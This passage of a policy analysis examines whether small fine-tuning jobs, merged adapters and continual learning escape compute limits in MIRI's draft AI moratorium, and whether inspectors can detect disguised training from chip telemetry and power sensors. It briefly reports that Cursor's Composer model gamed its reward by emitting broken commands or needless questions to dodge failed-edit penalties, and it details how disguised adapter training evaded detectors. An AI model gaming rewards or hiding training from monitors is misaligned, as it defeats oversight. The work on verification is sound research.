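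*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that a model's pass@k before reinforcement learning generally predicts how well it will perform afterward. A verifier could therefore measure each base model's pass@k once, with many attempts per question. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 256 attempts at each of 1,000 questions would take about 1.8e20 FLOP if the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens.

An ability that appears once in 256 attempts may be harmless until training makes it reliable. Reliability matters most when attempts are slow to test. Someone looking for a software flaw can run each proposed attack and keep the one that works. But testing each proposal for a laboratory procedure may take weeks, so a model that is right half the time is much more dangerous there than one that is right 1% of the time. An exemption that ignored improvements in reliability would allow training that adds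 this kind of danger.

### Evidence that training can add something new

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. *BroRL* (2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the clearest cases were letter puzzles on which the base model did poorly. *BroRL* increases the number of attempts per problem instead of the length of training. Yue and colleagues had raised that number from 8 to 32, which helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

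Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test by inventing a programming language for puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so the model couldn't have seen solutions during pre-training. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on 742 training problems, it solved all 100.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed because a model that never succeeds gets the same score every time and has nothing to learn from. For about 100 steps, the team gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for another 450 steps or so, and then its success rate rose suddenly. By then it had made about 422,000 attempts. If each attempt used 4,000 tokens, they would have taken about 5.4e19 FLOP in total, or about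 1/185 of 1e22 FLOP.

The base model might have solved a puzzle eventually, so whether training added a new capability depends partly on what counts as being able to solve something. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new capability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so in theory it can solve anything. In practice, it depends on how many attempts someone can make. The base model failed 12,800 times on Sun and colleagues' puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

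Several other studies found gains that persisted when models were allowed many attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* changed the training objective, and its model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one could solve within a large, fixed budget. *KARL* (2026) trained agents, which work through a task in several steps, and reports that they solved prompts the base model had never solved.

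Some of the gains are small. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on problems near the limit of what it can do. On MATH500, this raised one Qwen model's score from 49.8% to 60.4% with one attempt per problem, but only from 95.4% to 96.2% with 256 attempts, a difference of four problems.

Short, ordinary runs seem mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, while carefully designed runs can add new ones. Sun and colleagues reach a similar view and say the outcome depends on the rewards, the data and the difficulty of the task. Anyone drafting an exemption therefore cannot assume that a small run will only bring out abilities the model already had, or that testing the base model with many attempts will reveal everything a customer could train it to do.

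### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when their training rewards carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

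*Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. This limit may favor habits the model already has, such as working through problems in code.
- The model may have memorized the test. Given 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.
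- Stronger models may improve this way in general. Some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the second explanation and argues that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Formatting may also have contributed. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the original experiment left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and such details can considerably change the model's starting score.

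These findings weaken small-update results that rely on Qwen models and older tests. Morris and colleagues used Qwen2.5 for their main result, and found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained weights to reach the same performance. A verifier could check for the problem by repeating the training with random rewards and measuring how much of the gain remained. In the MATH500 experiment, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones.

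Newer tests help too. Qwen2.5, the base model for s1, came out before the AIME 2025 competition, so its pre-training could not have included those problems. Without forced extra thinking, s1 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 but only 26.7% on AIME 2025. The 2025 problems may have been harder, but DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 79.8% to 70.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues then retrained the model on the same questions with solutions written by R1, and that version scored 56.7% on the 2024 test and 50.0% on the 2025 test.

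Random rewards could also reveal abilities that ordinary testing misses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved during pre-training. The earliest versions barely improved with any rewards, while later ones improved when the rewards were correct. At some points in mid-training, some runs reached high accuracy with random rewards alone. If a model improves a lot this way, almost any customer job might have a similar effect, and a verifier would have reason to set a lower cap for that model.

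### Narrow and general gains

Most of these experiments tested models on the same kind of task they had trained on. The table shows how far below MIRI's two limits each run was and how the model did on other tasks.

| Experiment | Compute (FLOP) | Times below 1e22 / 1e23 | Gain on similar tasks | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 4.5e18 | 2,200 / 22,000 | 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 | 49.0% to 56.6% on science questions |
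| Morris and colleagues | At most 1.7e19 | 590 / 5,900 | 76% to 91% on school problems | Mathematics only |
| Yue and colleagues | About 2.8e19 | 360 / 3,600 | 10.2% to 28.3% on new problems | Mathematics only |
| Sun and colleagues | About 5.4e19 | 185 / 1,850 | 0% to 100% on one puzzle family | Weak where a problem needed a new approach |

The last entry in the table comes from separate tests in which Sun and colleagues had models write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Training carried over to harder versions of familiar problems and to combinations of skills the model had been trained on separately. It helped much less when a problem required an unfamiliar kind of solution.

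Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, training models to imitate worked mathematics solutions lowered their scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left the scores about the same. A single score for overall capability could therefore fall while the model became much better at the task its customer trained it for.

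These results are fairly reassuring if the exemption is meant to prevent a general advance in AI. None of the four runs made a model much better at everything, and s1, which came closest, had help from a stronger teacher. A verifier worried about hacking or weapons design has less reason to be reassured, because a large gain in one such subject would be enough to cause harm. A low compute limit would not rule out such a gain, so the verifier would still need tests in those subjects.

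### Frontier models

The models in these four experiments had at most 32 billion parameters. Experiments on smaller models have cost even less. *Tina* (2025) applied adapter-based reinforcement learning to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that this substantially improved the model's reasoning for about $9. The model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the $9 covered only the last step of its training.

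Tools for training much larger models exist. *Miles v0.1* (2026) provides tested settings for adapter-based reinforcement learning on several large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and Inkling. Training Kimi-K3.1-Pro on s1's 23.5 million tokens would take 9.8e18 FLOP and cost about $750 at the price Thinking Machines listed in November 2026.

How much such a model would gain is less clear. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained weights to get most of the benefit of full fine-tuning, and they expect models with trillions of parameters to be easy to adapt this way. But developers have already trained frontier models extensively with reinforcement learning, so these models already use much of what s1 brought out of Qwen. A customer would probably find more room for improvement in subjects the developer had neglected or deliberately left out, which could include those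 of most concern under a moratorium.

A verifier could measure how much capability a small update adds by running the four experiments on a frontier model before setting the allowance. Sun and colleagues' puzzle training, which needs the most compute of the four, would take about 1e21 FLOP with an adapter on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The training tokens would cost about $54,000, and the run would be small enough to need no approval under MIRI's draft.

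## Whether repeated updates and learning in service add up to a large training run

A developer can stop a full fine-tuning run, save the weights and the optimizer's state, and continue the next day with the same result as if the run had never stopped. A large run split into small pieces is therefore still a large run, but limits on single runs, like those in MIRI's draft, wouldn't cover it unless they came with a rule for adding the pieces together.

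Adapters less obviously add up to a large training run, because each one can change a model only in a limited way. Customers' fine-tuning jobs don't obviously add up either, because different people start them at different times with unrelated data.

### How small adapters can make a large change

The limit on an adapter is its rank. A matrix has rank 1 if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and higher rank if they are not. Here is a sum of two small matrices, with a semicolon between the rows:

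[1 2; 2 4] + [3 1; 3 1] = [4 3; 5 5]

In the first matrix, the second row is twice the first, and in the second matrix, the two rows are equal. Both matrices have rank 1, so a rank-1 adapter could produce either. But the rows of their sum are not multiples of each other, so the sum has rank 2, and no single rank-1 adapter could produce it.

The rank of a sum of matrices can be as high as the sum of their ranks. Merging 512 adapters of rank 16 into an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix could therefore, in principle, produce a full-rank change. A provider that merged a new adapter every day would merge that many in about 17 months. If the provider kept training the same adapter instead, the rank of the change would never exceed 16.

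A higher rank allows a wider range of weight changes, but training may not use that range. In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) tested whether training would use it. They trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, beginning each run with a period of ordinary training (a "warm start"). They then trained a rank-128 adapter for several thousand steps, merged it into the weights and repeated the process with a new one. At each restart they erased 99% of the optimizer's running averages, which would have steered the new adapter in the same direction as the old one.

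The table shows perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The middle column is for a single adapter that the team never merged. All the adapter runs had a warm start.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Single adapter | Merged adapters (ReLoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 33.81 | 34.73 | 34.46 |
| 130 million | 23.65 | 25.46 | 25.04 |
| 250 million | 22.39 | 22.86 | 22.48 |
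| 350 million | 18.66 | 19.73 | 19.32 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.83 | 18.23 | 17.27 |

For the largest model, merging closed about two thirds of the gap between a single adapter and ordinary training. The remaining difference is small, with a loss of about 2.85 for merging and 2.82 for ordinary training.

Much of the success depended on the warm start, which took up a third of the steps in the largest run. Without it, the 130-million-parameter model reached only 29.77. Merging adapters more often, every hundred steps or so, gave worse results at both sizes the team tried.

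Later studies left out the warm start and got poor results. Several of ReLoRA's developers worked on *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which reports a perplexity of 29.99 for a 350-million-parameter model trained with ReLoRA, compared with 19.43 for ordinary training. *Investigating ReLoRA* (Weiss, Africa and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in loss at 11 million parameters but a clear disadvantage for ReLoRA at 66 million. Both groups ran each experiment only once.

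These failures suggest that building a new model from scratch with small adapters would be hard. They are weaker evidence that improving an existing model would be hard, because every model in service when a moratorium begins has already had its warm start.

All these experiments were small, however. The 1.3-billion-parameter run took about 1.8e20 FLOP, roughly 1/55 of the amount at which MIRI's draft requires approval. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, of which 5.9 billion are active. Shravan grew it from a smaller model and trained it on a single server with eight GPUs, using adapters with 2.26 billion weights on top of a compressed base. Shravan abandoned periodic merging because it made training diverge at 120 billion parameters, although it had worked in experiments below 1 billion.

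The final model reached a training loss of 1.78, but Shravan did not run benchmarks, so its abilities are hard to judge. The run still shows that one server can train adapters for a very large model over a long period. MIRI's draft would leave a server with eight H100s unmonitored.

### Training many adapters at once

An operator could also split the work among adapters that train in parallel. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tried this on a small image classifier in *Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters*. They gave each of 32 rank-64 adapters its own share of the data. Every ten steps, the program averaged the adapters' changes and added the average to the main weights.

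On a set of images in 100 categories, the classifier got 73.73% right, compared with 71.97% for one trained the ordinary way. On a larger set with 1,000 categories, the method needed 40% more training examples to match ordinary training. Unlike ReLoRA, it needed no warm start. When Huh and colleagues merged one adapter at a time without a warm start, the result fell short of ordinary training.

An operator could use this method to disguise a large run as many customer jobs by putting a different customer's name on each adapter. But the operator would have to choose the data for all the adapters and merge them every few steps, which real customers would have no reason to do.

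### Forgetting

Training an adapter on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, measured how much a language model remembered after 100 training jobs in a row. Each job taught it 50 or 100 new questions and answers without showing it the old ones again. The team used three sets of material: random pairs of symbols, invented facts, and real questions the model had been unable to answer.

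After the last job, the model could answer only 1.2% of everything it had been taught. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1%. The team then combined four:

- The previous version of the model generated examples resembling its earlier lessons, and the team mixed these into the new training.
- Training penalized the new version for answering the current questions very differently from the previous version.
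- Training also penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier jobs.
- After each job, the team merged the adapter into the model and started a new one.

Together these brought the share to 34.9%. The generated examples and the merging helped most, and each worked better with the other. The improvement was large, but the model still lost about two thirds of what it had learned.

Forgetting limits a provider that trains one model on a succession of customers' data and then deletes the data. It is much less of an obstacle to an operator secretly splitting a large run into pieces, who can keep all the data and mix old examples into each new job. Transformer describes this as a common way for developers to prevent forgetting. The test was also severe, since it required exact recall of unrelated facts. A series of jobs that all train the model on programming would have more in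 common, and the later ones might reinforce what it learned in the earlier ones.

*In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan's talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposed that a model that can infer its task from context can direct its weight changes more precisely. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why adapters tend to resist forgetting.

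A network can also lose its ability to learn new things. In 2023, Dohare and colleagues trained an image classifier on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about as good as a simple linear model. The team largely prevented the decline by resetting a few little-used parts of the network during training. The classifier was far smaller than most language models, which may lose this ability more slowly.

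### Merging adapters from different customers

A provider with thousands of customer adapters might try to combine them into one stronger model. The experiment by Huh and colleagues suggests that training the adapters separately makes this harder. When their adapters trained for 20 steps between merges instead of 10, accuracy fell from 73.73% to 66.80%, and at 100 steps it was 61.04%. Between merges, each adapter was correcting a copy of the model that lacked the other adapters' new changes.

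Customers' adapters train separately for much longer than those in the experiment. If each training step uses 32,000 tokens, the insurer's job takes about 300 steps. The adapters in the experiment were also learning the same task from similar data, whereas the insurer's letters have little in common with a hospital's notes.

*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that language model adapters that work well alone can damage each other when combined. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) locates one such conflict in the network's last layers.

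Published studies often report losses of more than 20 percentage points from simple merging. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) attributes some of this to faulty adapters, and recommends checking before merging that each adapter was made for the right base model and actually changes it. Simply adding together adapters that passed these checks caused almost no loss. But none of these adapters clearly improved the model's score on school mathematics problems on its own, so there was little improvement for merging to destroy.

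Some recent methods reduce the damage from combining adapters. Tang and colleagues can predict from the first few percent of training whether two adapters will combine well, so a provider could select compatible ones early. *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines several adapters into one no larger than the originals, with less loss than earlier methods of this kind.

Methods for merging adapters aim to preserve what each adapter could already do. Merging ten customers' adapters might produce a model with ten specialties, but a long training run on one subject can take a model beyond what any short job achieves. There is no good evidence that merging unrelated adapters has the same effect. The evidence that short jobs add up to a large training run is much stronger when one operator plans the whole series.

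### Products that learn from their users

Cursor already runs a planned series of this kind. In March 2026, it described a system that retrains its Composer coding model on what users do with it. Software on the user's computer records signals such as whether the user kept an edit. Cursor turns these signals into rewards, trains the model on them and releases a new version. Cursor reports that it can repeat this process every five hours.

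The technique is reinforcement learning on interactions with real users instead of simulated tasks. Cursor uses it because people are harder to simulate than computers. It also saves compute, because the model learns from answers it has already given to paying customers.

The measured gains were modest. According to daily.dev's summary, users of Composer 1.5 kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These figures describe how people used the product, so they could improve if the model became less annoying without getting better at programming.

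The model also learned to cheat by producing broken commands or asking the user unnecessary questions instead of making edits, which let it avoid Cursor's penalty for failed edits.

A rough calculation shows how the compute adds up. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both use Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, as their base. If each update of such a model trained on 1 billion tokens, it would take

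6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9e20 FLOP

or about a fiftieth of the amount that needs approval under MIRI's draft. But a new version every five hours makes about 1,750 a year, for a total of 3.4e23 FLOP. The series would pass the draft's post-training cap of 1e23 in about 109 days. The number of tokens is an assumption, although Cursor does collect billions of them.

The leading general-purpose models do not appear to learn this way. Transformer reported in January 2026 that their weights were still fixed after deployment. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that someone would solve continual learning in a satisfying way during 2026, but in August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was still writing about it as something to come. No developer is publicly known to have released a leading model since then that updates its own weights from everyday use. Cursor's product is therefore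 an exception, but even its learning happens in a training system separate from the servers, which answer with fixed weights until the next version arrives.

### Models that change their weights while answering

In test-time training, the serving program itself updates some of the weights as it processes a request. Google's Titans design does this with its memory module, a small network that learns to return a stored item when it receives a matching cue. For each new piece of text, the program makes an update of roughly this form:

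M ← (1 − a)M − b × gradient of ‖M(k) − v‖²

M is the memory's weights, k is the cue, and v is the item the memory should return. The gradient is large when the memory's answer is far from v, so surprising text changes the weights most. b sets how quickly the memory learns, and a sets how quickly it forgets. The full version also carries part of each update into the next.

This uses the same basic method as ordinary training, but the goal is for the memory to store what is in the current text. Pre-training has already fixed how the rest of the model uses the memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 forum post that reviews this research, reports that a fine-tuned Titans model answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered through a million tokens. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters.

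Google's later Nested Learning work treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only two speeds. Attention adapts immediately to each new token but keeps nothing afterward, while the weights never change during use. Google's experimental model, Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds between these two. Some change after every short stretch of text and others much less often, so new information can pass gradually into the slower blocks while they keep the old information.

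In one experiment, the team replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with blocks of this kind and trained it on 15 billion more tokens. The model then had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from text in its context. An ordinary model lost much of its ability to translate the first language when it was given the second. The modified model, with three levels of updating blocks, scored nearly as well as it would have if it had learned only one language.

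That conversion took about 7.2e20 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the amount that requires approval under MIRI's draft. An operator could therefore convert an existing model into one that learns in use without needing approval under the compute threshold, though the draft's restrictions on research into new training methods might still prevent it.

Researchers disagree about how important the work is. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it probably just makes models forget a little less. He added that people still have to feed such models neatly prepared data. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said he doubted the work was enough to solve continual learning. The version of Hope that the team trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

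Cost is another obstacle. A server is efficient because thousands of users share the same weights, and it loses that efficiency if every conversation changes them. Titans changes only a small module, but almost all of Hope's weights can change during a session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects that at first, either a provider will compute an update once and share it among many users, or a large company will pay for its own continually updated model.

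### Patel's argument about pooled learning

Patel thinks learning from use could become the main way models improve. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he argues that AI will not do whole jobs as well as people if it can only leave itself notes between sessions. He compares this to a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom reads the previous student's notes before trying. None of them learns to play, however long the line is, because the skill has to build up in one person through practice.

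Patel expects that if models could build up experience in their weights, the developer with the most users would pull ahead. A better model would attract more users with harder work, and their feedback would improve it further. Developers would also release models sooner. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it in June 2026. A model that learned mainly from customers would lose four months of learning in a delay like that.

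The argument depends on combining what a model learns from different people. Patel distinguishes between updating one user's copy of the weights and pooling many such copies into the main model. Patel thinks pooling may be technically harder but that developers will eventually solve it.

Cursor already does some of this by collecting the records of its users' sessions and training one model on all of them, which avoids the problem of merging separately trained weights. The rest is a forecast. No leading model is known to update daily from millions of sessions, and research on merging gives only limited support to the idea that separately trained copies will combine well. Patel's claim that the leader would gain an advantage also assumes that more user data will keep improving the model, but Cursor's published gains are a few percent.

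The argument matters for a moratorium because the model would learn from permitted use. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters learned each day from a million sessions of 10,000 tokens. Each day's training would take 6e21 FLOP, which MIRI's draft allows without a report. A year of this training would take about 2.2e24 FLOP, roughly two thirds of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

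Personal copies of a whole model would probably remain rare. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 answers at once, and that one person running a private copy might use over 100 times as much compute per answer. Large companies have enough traffic to run their own copies efficiently. For everyone else, a small adapter on shared weights uses far less compute per answer, if it can hold what the model needs to learn.

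### Learning outside the weights

A model can also gain a lot from experience without any change to its weights. A coding assistant that fails to install a program can record the correct steps in a file and read them next time. Chat memory and document search work the same way, and coding tools load a file of project instructions at the start of each session.

Long context helps too. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that 128,000 tokens hold about as much as a 300-page book. Some models can now read more than a million tokens. A model can learn a notation or a writing style from a few examples in its context and use it for the rest of the session. Developers also train models to manage their own context, for example by replacing the details of a finished subtask with a summary. One such method needs a tenth as much active context.

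Copies of a model can share notes as easily as weights. If a million copies could all read and add to one library of solutions, a discovery by any of them would be available to the rest within minutes. They would not have to merge adapters, and new entries would leave old ones intact.

Researchers and commentators disagree about how much a model can learn without changes to its weights. Patel's example of the saxophone students suggests that some skills cannot be taught through notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that learning from context probably recombines ideas a model already has, while changing the weights might let it form new ones. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, thinks developers can keep scaling present systems and get something indistinguishable from human learning. Under a moratorium, developers could not scale up the base model,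 but they could still improve its notes and search tools.

### How MIRI's definition sorts these cases

MIRI's draft and the treaty from If Anyone Builds It share a definition of training that covers optimizing a model's parameters by gradients or by any other search or learning method. The treaty's separate restrictions on research do not cover methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

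The table applies this definition to the cases above.

| Case | Do weights change? | Is it a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, chat memory and document search | No | No |
| Examples in a long context | No | No, on the ordinary reading |
| Retraining on user interactions, as at Cursor | Yes, in each new version | Yes |
| Test-time training that the server discards after each conversation | Yes, temporarily | Yes |
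| Continual learning that the model keeps | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, but with no clear end |
| Adding finished adapters to the base weights | Yes | Unclear |

The last case, merging adapters, is unclear. The jobs that produced the adapters were training runs, but the merge itself might not be, because adding two matrices is arithmetic and optimizes nothing. If the provider tried many ways of weighting the adapters and kept the one that scored best, that would be a search, and the definition would cover it.

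When a model keeps learning in service, it is hard to decide what counts as one training run. A single request might take very little training compute, but the total grows for as long as the model stays in service. If each request counts as a separate run, the model may never reach a compute limit, but if its whole time in service counts as one run, a popular model will eventually exceed any limit.

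The definition also ignores how long learning lasts. It would count a Titans model as constantly training even if the model erased its memory after every conversation, but it would not count a shared library of notes that grew for years. A rule that serving hardware may run only approved, unchanging models would likewise forbid the Titans model and allow the library, unless the approved list also covered the software and files around the model.

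Nested Learning makes even the line between context and weights less clear. It describes ordinary attention as a memory that solves a small fitting problem for every token, much as Titans does with gradients. The main difference is that attention keeps the result in a temporary store that grows with the text, while Titans keeps it in a fixed-size set of weights. A service using ordinary attention and one using Titans could therefore retain the same conversation equally well and delete it at the same moment, but only the one using Titans would be carrying out a training run.

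A treaty could exempt weight changes that the server discards at the end of each conversation. To prevent abuse, the exemption would have to require the operator to restore the original weights and keep no copy of the changed ones. The treaty would then treat Titans the same way as long context, but the exemption would not address what a model accumulates in notes.

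## Whether inspectors can tell small training jobs from serving

Most of the rules above depend on the verifier knowing when an operator changes a model's weights. Rerunning a sample of the model's answers would be a thorough check, but the complete system for doing this has only been designed. A simpler approach is to measure the hardware's power use, memory and network traffic for signs of training. Several research groups tried this in 2026, and their methods detected openly run training much more easily than small, disguised adapter jobs.

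### The physical signs of training

Full training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as reading it, because of the backward pass. The optimizer step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly. Network traffic also rises when several machines train a model together, because each works on different examples and they have to combine their gradients before they update the weights. Machines that serve customers have no gradients to combine, and one customer's answer does not depend on another's.

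All these signs are weaker for adapters. The table compares full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model with training a rank-16 adapter for it.

| | Full fine-tuning | Rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the backward pass | Twice the forward pass | About the same as the forward pass |
| Weights changed by each optimizer step | 70 billion | 207 million |
| Size of the gradients, at 16 bits each | 140 gigabytes | 0.4 gigabytes |

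An adapter job may produce no traffic between servers. The insurer's model takes up 140 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so the whole job fits on one machine.

Some serving also resembles training. Processing a long prompt keeps a chip about as busy as a training step does. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip. In 101 of them, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A single measure of how hard a chip is working therefore can't separate serving from training, and a verifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

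### Why reinforcement learning resembles serving

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because much of it consists of rollouts, which the model generates the same way it generates answers to customers. In the *SRT* (2026) experiments, rollouts took an average of 65% of training time across four algorithms on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts take up to 70% of computational resources when each can run to 16,000 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the share depends on the model, the task and the setup.

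These shares are much larger than rollouts' share of the arithmetic, which is a quarter when the trainer uses each rollout once. They are larger because a model generates text one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. Ordinary serving has the same bottleneck, so sensor readings from rollout generation and serving also look alike.

Developers increasingly run rollouts and training on separate machines, according to *ReFlow* (2026). The rollout machines then perform no backward passes or optimizer steps, and each new adapter version they load is the same size as a customer's adapter.

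### Readings from the chips' own counters

Nvidia's chips continuously measure their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data transfers. Software can read these measurements once a second without slowing the chip, and they contain nothing about the model or its data.

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such measurements from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers built a classifier to detect whether a chip is training from 30 seconds of readings. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else as training.

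They then spent five rounds trying to disguise training from the classifier and improving the classifier in response. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left each of 20 types out of its training examples in turn and measured how often it detected that type. It detected 92.2% on average. When training was spread across several chips, it detected at least 99.6% of every type.

Disguised adapter training was the hardest to detect. When the person hiding the job had studied an earlier version of the classifier, the new version caught only 42.6% of adapter training, compared with 87.4% of full fine-tuning. After training on examples of these disguises, the classifier caught them all. A verifier could therefore learn to recognize a method after discovering it, but an operator who wanted only one good adapter might have finished by then.

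The tests have several gaps that matter for small jobs. Only 42 of the runs were ordinary adapter training that nobody had tried to hide. No run used more than one server, and none involved a server answering many users at once, where an operator could most easily fit in adapter training alongside customers' requests. The results also assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings. Guaranteeing that would require tamper-resistant hardware, which has not been built.

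### How false alarms add up

Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 records from chips that only served models. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 of them. If the inspector also checked 100 records from training, the classifier would flag about 99 of those. About a quarter of the 405 flags would then be correct. With 10 training records instead of 100, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

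The 3.06% false-alarm rate covers all the non-training work in the study, so the rate for a real serving cluster could be higher or lower. But at that rate, a large cluster would produce too many false alarms to investigate individually. One chip produces 2,880 thirty-second records a day, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce 28.8 million, of which about 880,000 would be false alarms.

The inspector could wait for several flags in a row, which would remove most false alarms due to chance but not those from a legitimate workload that always resembles training, which the classifier would keep flagging. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce both kinds of false alarm, but it would also miss more training, probably starting with adapter jobs, which show the weakest signs. The inspector might do better to use the flags to choose which work to rerun.

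### Power measured outside the chip

A verifier that does not trust the operator's readings can attach its own sensor to the power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one H200, taking ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, using 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 other kinds of computation. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The optimizer step was the clearest sign of training.

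They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for adapter training mixed with serving. The optimizer step took up only about 1% of each of those recordings, and the classifier judged each recording as a whole.

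Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during the optimizer step. This raised detection of the disguised adapter training to at least 98%. They tuned the rule to cause no new false alarms on one set of recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back.

The improvement suggests that a fast sensor can detect even a very short optimizer step, and that the weaker results came partly from averaging over too long a period. But the tests used only one chip, and nobody tried to disguise training to evade the new rule. The inference recordings also covered only the reading of prompts, while real servers spend much of their time generating answers, which uses the chip differently.

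The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the study's reported examples. That would be very expensive for a company with a months-long training run. But if the insurer's full fine-tuning job normally takes 15 minutes, a 69% reduction would lengthen it to about 48 minutes. The slowdown is therefore a much weaker deterrent to small jobs than to large ones.

### Checking for declared work instead of training

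A detector can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200 by recording the current it drew while idle, while processing prompts and while generating answers. The detector then compared new readings with these recordings, without having seen any examples of training.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in a busy serving cluster. The model was very small, at 168 million parameters, and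 Kimpson did not test the diluted adapter training that had caused trouble in the two earlier studies.

An alarm from this system means only that the work was undeclared. The system was in alarm almost continuously while the chip ran undeclared computation that looked permitted and had nothing to do with AI. It also flagged honest work that was missing from the reference. When Kimpson removed prompt reading from the reference, the system flagged every period of it. An operator serving many models would therefore have to declare and record much more work than this experiment covered. The operator would also have to repeat the recordings over several days, because with a reference taken from a few minutes on one day, the system flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

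### One meter for a whole data center

A single meter on the building's power supply would be simpler than attaching sensors to every chip in a large cluster, and it could detect large training runs. In these runs, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange gradients and begin again, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second.

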